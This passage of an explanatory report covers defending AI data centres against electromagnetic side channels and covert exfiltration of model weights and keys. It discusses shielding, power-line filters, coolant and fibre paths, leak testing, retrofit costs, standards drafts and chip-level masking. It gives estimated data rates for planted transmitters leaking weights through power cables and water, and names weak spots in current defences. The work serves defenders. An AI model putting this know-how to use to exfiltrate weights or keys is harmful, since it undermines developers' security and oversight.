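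MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 thousandths of a millimetre at 800 megahertz, the memory frequency that one of the fastest software-only covert channels used. A steel sheet 1 millimetre thick is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs some 1,200 decibels, leaving nothing for any instrument to detect.

For a magnetic field that changes only 1,000 times a second, the frequency is 800,000 times lower, so by the formula the skin depth is about 900 times greater, or 6 millimetres. The same sheet would absorb little more than 1 decibel. In practice steel responds more strongly to slow magnetic fields than to fast ones, which might shrink the skin depth to 0.6 millimetres and raise the loss to about 15 decibels, which is still very little protection.

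Real products show the same pattern. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists 110 decibels of attenuation at 1 gigahertz but only 20 decibels for magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz. The first figure is 110 rather than 1,200 probably because some of the signal leaks through seams and doors, so a thicker wall would not help much.

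Shielding's weakness at low frequencies matters less for weights than for keys. A field that changes 1,000 times a second can't show what a chip does in a billionth of a second. But a planted program could use such a field to send out a key, which is short enough to transmit within minutes even at one bit a second.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require racks that handle the most sensitive models to provide 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. They attribute the figure to NSA 94-106, the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), but in that document those numbers apply to the power-line filters, and a separate graph sets the limits for the walls. ETS-Lindgren markets an enclosure for NSA 94-106 work that provides only 20 decibels against low-frequency magnetic fields, so the draft probably requires more attenuation at low frequencies than the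 specification does. Thiergart and colleagues list the attenuation that racks should provide among their open questions.

### How much attenuation is enough

In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. Moving a listener from 1 metre away to 100 metres away weakens the signal 10,000-fold, or by 40 decibels. Losses in decibels add up, so 100 metres of open ground and a 60-decibel enclosure together weaken the signal by 100 decibels.

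The earlier experiments let us estimate how much protection this gives. Horvath and colleagues needed 2 million traces to identify one weight of a language model from a metre away, with a good deal of help. BarraCUDA recorded about 2 million traces a day. If the listener's background noise stays the same, a signal with a hundredth of the power takes 100 times as many traces.

| Protection | Attenuation | Recording time for one weight |
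|---|---|---|
| Antenna 1 metre away | 0 dB | 1 day |
| 100 metres of open ground | 40 dB | 27 years |
| Shielded enclosure with 60 dB | 60 dB | 2,700 years |
| Enclosure and open ground together | 100 dB | 27 million years |

An antenna that collected 100 times as much power would cut the 27 years to about 100 days, so distance alone gives only a small safety margin against a well-equipped state. Metal shielding gives a much larger one. Even a moderate enclosure would be ample against the published attacks on weights. The reasons for 100 decibels of shielding are unpublished methods, attacks on keys, and planted transmitters.

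The 60-decibel figure comes from NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a specification from the US Navy's engineering command. It is the minimum for radio waves in enclosures that a crew can take apart and move. For magnetic fields, the minimum is 20 decibels at 10 kilohertz. The specification covers enclosures of less than 50 square metres. A data hall can be a hundred times that size, and designers of anything over the limit have to consult the command first.

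### Letting air, water and light through

Radio waves pass easily through a hole wider than about half their wavelength, which is 19 centimetres at 800 megahertz and 1.5 centimetres at 10 gigahertz. An ordinary air duct would therefore let them through a shield. The usual solution is a metal honeycomb. Each cell is a tube too narrow for the waves to travel along, so they die away inside it while air flows through. NAVFAC suggests cells 3 to 6 millimetres wide and requires such tubes to be at least five times as long as they are wide.

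Honeycomb restricts airflow, though. Suppose a rack holds 72 accelerators of 1 kilowatt each, and air carries away all their heat while warming by 15 degrees Celsius. The rack then needs about 4 cubic metres of air a second. At 3 metres a second, the speed at which NAVFAC sets one of its limits on air resistance, that flow requires 1.3 square metres of honeycomb for the intake and the same for the exhaust, which is about the whole front and back of a rack.

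Liquid cooling reduces the problem, because water carries far more heat through a much smaller hole. But a metal pipe can pick up signals inside the enclosure and conduct them outside, so NAVFAC requires at least 15 centimetres of non-conducting pipe just beyond the wall. The water in the pipe still conducts. MIRI calculates that a planted transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits a second through 2 metres of treated coolant, though nobody has tested this experimentally. At 300 kilobits a second, sending out the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculations, at 8 bits a weight, would take about three weeks.

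MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank, which breaks the electrical path, stops ultrasound from travelling along the water and exposes any hidden cable. An operator would then have to pump the water back up to pressure and keep it clean, and MIRI doesn't give a separate cost for this.

Optical fibres are easier to get through a shield, because glass doesn't carry electrical signals. However, a fibre cable can contain a metal strengthening wire, which NAVFAC doesn't allow through the opening. The light is harder to control, because planted hardware could hide data in an extra colour or in tiny changes of timing and send it down a legitimate fibre. The defender can stop this by converting all outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light. A cluster used only to answer users' requests needs a handful of converters for its outside connections,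 while one used to train large models across several enclosures needs hundreds per enclosure.

### Power cables, and red and black wiring

The openings for power cables are the hardest to close, because the cables are thick conductors that have to stay connected. A filter lets through the mains current, which alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and blocks higher frequencies. The NSA specification requires power filters to weaken everything from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by at least 100 decibels while losing no more than 2% of the voltage. NAVFAC suggests a range that starts higher, at 14 kilohertz, for its strictest filters, and requires a separate filter for every conductor that enters.

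MIRI examined the frequencies below the blocked range, where commercial filters of this kind typically let through a band several kilohertz wide. By the earlier Shannon–Hartley calculation, a planted transmitter could send between 10 and 67 kilobits a second over a 10-kilohertz band, depending on how strong its signal is relative to the noise. MIRI's design has 64 power cables for each group of eight racks, so transmitters on all of them could send a total of 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits a second. At those rates, sending out the 70-billion-weight model would take between a day and a half and ten days. Filters alone are therefore not enough against planted hardware, although they should stop the fast natural signals that might reveal weights.

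To close the gap, MIRI proposes adding random noise to each cable. Because the defender generates the noise, it can subtract it from its own sensor's readings, but the thief can't. MIRI thinks this would limit the leak through each cable to tens of bits a second.

No filter can hide slow changes in demand, so a meter outside would still show when a training run starts, unless the site has large batteries.

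A related Cold War rule separates "red" wiring, which carries secrets in readable form, from "black" wiring, which carries encrypted or ordinary signals. A black wire beside a red one can pick up the red wire's signal and carry it out of the building, as telephone lines and water pipes did in the NSA's early tests. Engineers keep the two apart, ground and shield them, and put filters where they have to meet.

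Thiergart and colleagues apply the terms red and black to areas instead of wires. Systems in their Red Zones can hold protected information or reach it over the network, and systems in Black Zones can't. They ban wireless devices from Red Zones and want alarmed, hardened conduits for cables that carry traffic out of the most sensitive areas, even when the traffic is encrypted. They also want hardware that caps how fast data can leave over the network. This cap would achieve little if a planted component could send megabits through the power cables, so the cap and the defences against such leaks depend on each other. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

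Red/black separation suits an office, where the secret passes through a few machines and the other wiring can run elsewhere. It is less suited to an AI rack, where power cables and management-controller wiring run within centimetres of the accelerators that hold the weights.

### Testing for leaks

There are two kinds of emission test. In the first, a laboratory can run known data through a piece of equipment and look for emissions that vary with the data. The second, the ordinary interference test, checks only how strong the emissions are, which is why van Eck's computer screens could meet the proposed limits and still reveal their text. NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 is a standard for the first kind. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as the rule for protecting whole rooms, but it gives only indirect guidance on that.

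Today's accelerators would probably do badly in such a test, since ModelSpy could recognise the layers of a model running on consumer graphics cards from metres away. Redesigning the chips would take years, so for now the rack or the building has to provide the protection.

The other kind of test checks the barrier. Engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, and compare the reading with one taken with no wall in the way. Under the NSA specification, they check doors, ducts, filters and joints, and at least one place for every 180 square feet of surface. The worst reading is the result for the whole enclosure. A shielded hall 100 metres long, 50 wide and 6 high has nearly 12,000 square metres of walls, floor and ceiling, so it would need about 700 test places. Shielding racks singly or in small groups avoids such a large enclosure but multiplies the number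 of doors and joints.

An enclosure needs further testing after it first passes. Under the specification, it should keep its performance for five years with routine maintenance. An AI company may replace its hardware sooner than that, and every new cable or pipe makes another opening that needs a test.

The Council of the EU notes that customers often lack the knowledge or facilities to verify a TEMPEST product and have to rely on the seller, though they can ask a national authority for a certificate. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own security chief certify its facility, but they acknowledge that this may give less assurance than a government's approval.

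### Can an existing data centre be retrofitted?

In May 2026 MIRI estimated that the parts needed to suppress leaks from eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price at $4 million a rack. The design puts a cheap sheet-metal enclosure around the eight racks and more metal between them. Air, cables and pipes enter through passages with at least two right-angle turns. Inside, transmitters aim radio noise at the racks while sensors check for unexpected signals. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone tunnelled in and drilled upwards.

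Steel is the cheapest part of an enclosure. MIRI estimates that the raw metal costs $310 to $445, and expects power filters and radio equipment to make up most of the total cost. The filters are also the main reason its cost estimate has such a wide range. Manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order, so MIRI based its low figure on the cost of their components plus a margin.

The estimate rests on several assumptions, and some of them don't hold for a company that fears theft:

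- **The opponent must not be caught.** MIRI had in mind an owner who is secretly breaking an international agreement, not a spy service that can afford to lose an implant.
- **A small leak is acceptable.** The design tolerates a few kilobits a second, which is too slow for stealing a large model but more than enough for a key.
- **Many others buy the same parts.** The prices assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide.
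- **Guards and inspections cost extra.** Taking apart ten racks in one inspection could disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware.

The estimate may also leave out some of the hardware. For clusters that train large models, MIRI puts the cost of the converters that clean up outgoing light at a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost. Even 1% of the cost of eight racks is $320,000, more than twice the estimate's upper end. The study took three weeks, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before trusting the design.

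Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, hold that existing sites can't be retrofitted. They disagree with MIRI less than it appears, because MIRI set a narrower goal. MIRI wanted to slow any leak from a guarded building to a very low rate, while Harris and Harris want to keep out a state that may already have planted components throughout the supply chain. An enclosure would limit what such a component could transmit but would not remove it or stop it from sabotaging the servers.

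Some protections are hard to add later. An owner can't easily buy 100 metres of land around a city building or put shielding under a floor that already carries loaded racks. Thiergart and colleagues say accelerators need their security features before the design goes to the factory. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells government departments to assess emanations as early as they can, because changes cost more once a system exists. Given MIRI's estimate, the price of parts is unlikely to be the obstacle, but nobody has yet built a protected cluster to find out whether the parts would work together while it runs.

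### What current standards ask for

Most AI data centres are under no pressure to take these measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train leading models, and found that the standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. It advises companies to start from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and add what AI requires.

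The catalogue's existing control for emissions requires organisations to follow national policy according to how sensitive their information is. A private company's model weights usually have no official classification, so the control has little effect unless someone specifies what it means for them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does this by specifying radio shielding for the whole Red Zone, dedicated equipment to clean up its power, and shielded racks as a second barrier.

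Its construction rules come from ICD 705, the American directive for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These rules are strong on walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing but weaker on radio waves. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, typical ICD 705 designs don't shield the floor or ceiling and leave out filters, shielded doors and honeycomb vents. A government TEMPEST specialist may ask for some of these after assessing the site. The first part, *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, explains that the directive often relies on distance to the edge of the property, whereas NSA 94-106 requires shielding on all six sides. A developer that followed only ICD 705 could therefore build a room that was physically very secure but still leaked radio signals.

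The US government's draft for AI data centres hardly discusses emanations. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which NIST published in July as SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) mention side-channel attacks only briefly, as a risk when several customers share hardware. They leave the building, power and cooling to a separate project. That division makes sense for most purposes, but emanations involve both the computer, where the signal starts, and the building, through which it leaves. Guo and Tomlinson say there are no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres.

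This may change. At a NIST workshop in July 2026, Thiergart presented the SL5 draft, and other talks covered a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3 and a framework for whole data centres (NIST, 2026). The SL5 draft is only at version 0.1 and does not yet specify which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should count as.

### Inspecting the hardware

Shielding limits what an implant can send, and inspection is meant to find the implant before it sends anything. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also recommend testing a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work. MIRI notes that firms looking for counterfeit electronic parts already compare the insides of components with those of a known-good sample.

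The bugs missed in Moscow show that inspectors need to X-ray whole machines, not only the most likely hiding places, and compare the images with those of a clean machine. For AI servers, it is harder to find a machine known to be clean. If someone altered the design before manufacture, every copy contains the alteration, including the one the inspector believes is clean.

Sampling brings another difficulty. If a fraction p of the machines has been altered, and an inspector thoroughly checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

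P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 13 of the Moscow embassy's roughly 250 Selectrics, or 5%, contained bugs. Checking ten at random would have given about a 41% chance of finding at least one bugged machine, and a 95% chance would have required checking 56. These figures assume that a check never misses a bug, which the 1978 inspection shows to be optimistic.

Inspecting a sample of racks is unlikely to find implants if a large site has only a few. If 1% of racks contain an implant, tearing down ten racks costs up to $40 million and has less than a 10% chance of finding one. That chance may be enough to deter an owner who must never be caught, but it would not reassure a developer, who could lose a key to a single implant.

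X-rays can reveal an extra part on a circuit board, as they did inside the typewriter's metal bar, but they may miss an extra circuit within a chip, which is much smaller. To find one like the Wi-Fi circuit that Barbaza and colleagues designed, an inspector might have to take the chip apart. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor from the factory could bypass every other protection, and want chip makers to guard against tampering from design through to assembly.

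Seals help after that stage. MIRI suggests casting the defender's own devices in clear resin full of reflective particles. The particles form a random pattern that a forger can't copy, much like the microscopic marks on the NSA's staples in 1984. But a seal only shows that nobody has opened the device since the defender recorded the pattern.

### Changing the signal inside the chip

Designers can also make the chip's signal less informative, so that less depends on the walls. They have three main methods.

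The first defence is to add noise. This delays a listener but doesn't stop him, because he can average the noise away. Making the noise ten times larger forces him to collect about 100 times as many traces, but the power the chip needs to produce it also rises quickly. In the test by Maia and colleagues, a background program had to take up nearly half of the graphics card to hide a model's layers. A separate transmitter, as in MIRI's design, can produce noise without taking up the accelerator, but it can't protect against a probe on the chip.

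The second method is to shuffle the order of operations. To average many runs, an attacker needs the same multiplication to happen at the same moment each time. If it can happen at any of 16 moments, it will fall at the moment a simple attack measures in only about one run in 16. The signal in the average becomes 16 times weaker, so the attacker needs about 256 times as many traces. More careful analysis reduces that factor. Shuffling adds little arithmetic, and it worked well in the *BlackJack* test, though only on a small network and a purpose-built chip. Shuffling within a layer protects the weights but not the architecture, because the order of the layers remains visible.

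The third and strongest method is masking. The chip splits each secret number into random parts and never handles the whole. For example, if the secret is 7 on a clock face, the chip might store it as 3 plus 4 on one run and as 10 plus 9 on the next, since 19 hours on a clock also comes to 7. Each part is equally likely to be any hour, so measuring one part reveals nothing about the secret. The chip multiplies the input by each part separately and adds the results.

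A listener now has to combine readings of both parts, which multiplies the noise in one by the noise in the other. The number of traces needed therefore grows with the fourth power of the noise instead of its square. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, the listener needs roughly 10,000 traces instead of 100, and would need roughly a million if there were three parts.

Splitting the weights adds a great deal of work for a large model. With two parts, the chip has to do each multiplication by a weight twice and fetch twice as much data from memory. To renew the split for each token, a model with 70 billion weights needs 70 billion random numbers, or 1.75 trillion a second at 25 tokens a second. Ordinary 16-bit fractions don't wrap round as hours on a clock do, so splitting one at random can't hide it perfectly. The chip also needs special circuits for steps that aren't simple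 multiplication and addition, such as setting negative numbers to zero.

Thiergart and colleagues don't include masking, added noise or shuffling in their list of security features for accelerators. That seems reasonable for weights, since putting metal around a rack costs far less than doubling the arithmetic to mask it. Masking still makes sense for the small circuits that handle keys. Makers of edge devices have more reason to protect the weights this way too, because the device's owner can put a probe inside any enclosure.

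### What confidential computing leaves out

Confidential computing uses hardware features to let a model's owner check a processor before giving it the key. These features also isolate the program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the people who run the machine. Guo and Tomlinson describe the data as staying encrypted and isolated from operators, operating systems and hackers, but they don't mention emanations.

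The description is fair for attacks through software. But the chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and processing them produces the same kind of signal as on any other chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial versions are not meant to resist physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, some of the isolation also depends on the server's main processor. The draft therefore calls for more than current products offer: accelerators that can shut out the main processor by themselves, encrypted links between chips, and protection against tampering wherever data exist in readable form.

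Those features would still help indirectly. Encrypted links would make a probe on the wiring between two accelerators almost useless. Strict control over which software can run would make it harder to plant a program that signals through the memory or the power supply. A component hidden elsewhere in the server could send only encrypted weights, unless it could also get the key. But a sensor beside the accelerator would still pick up much the same emanations.
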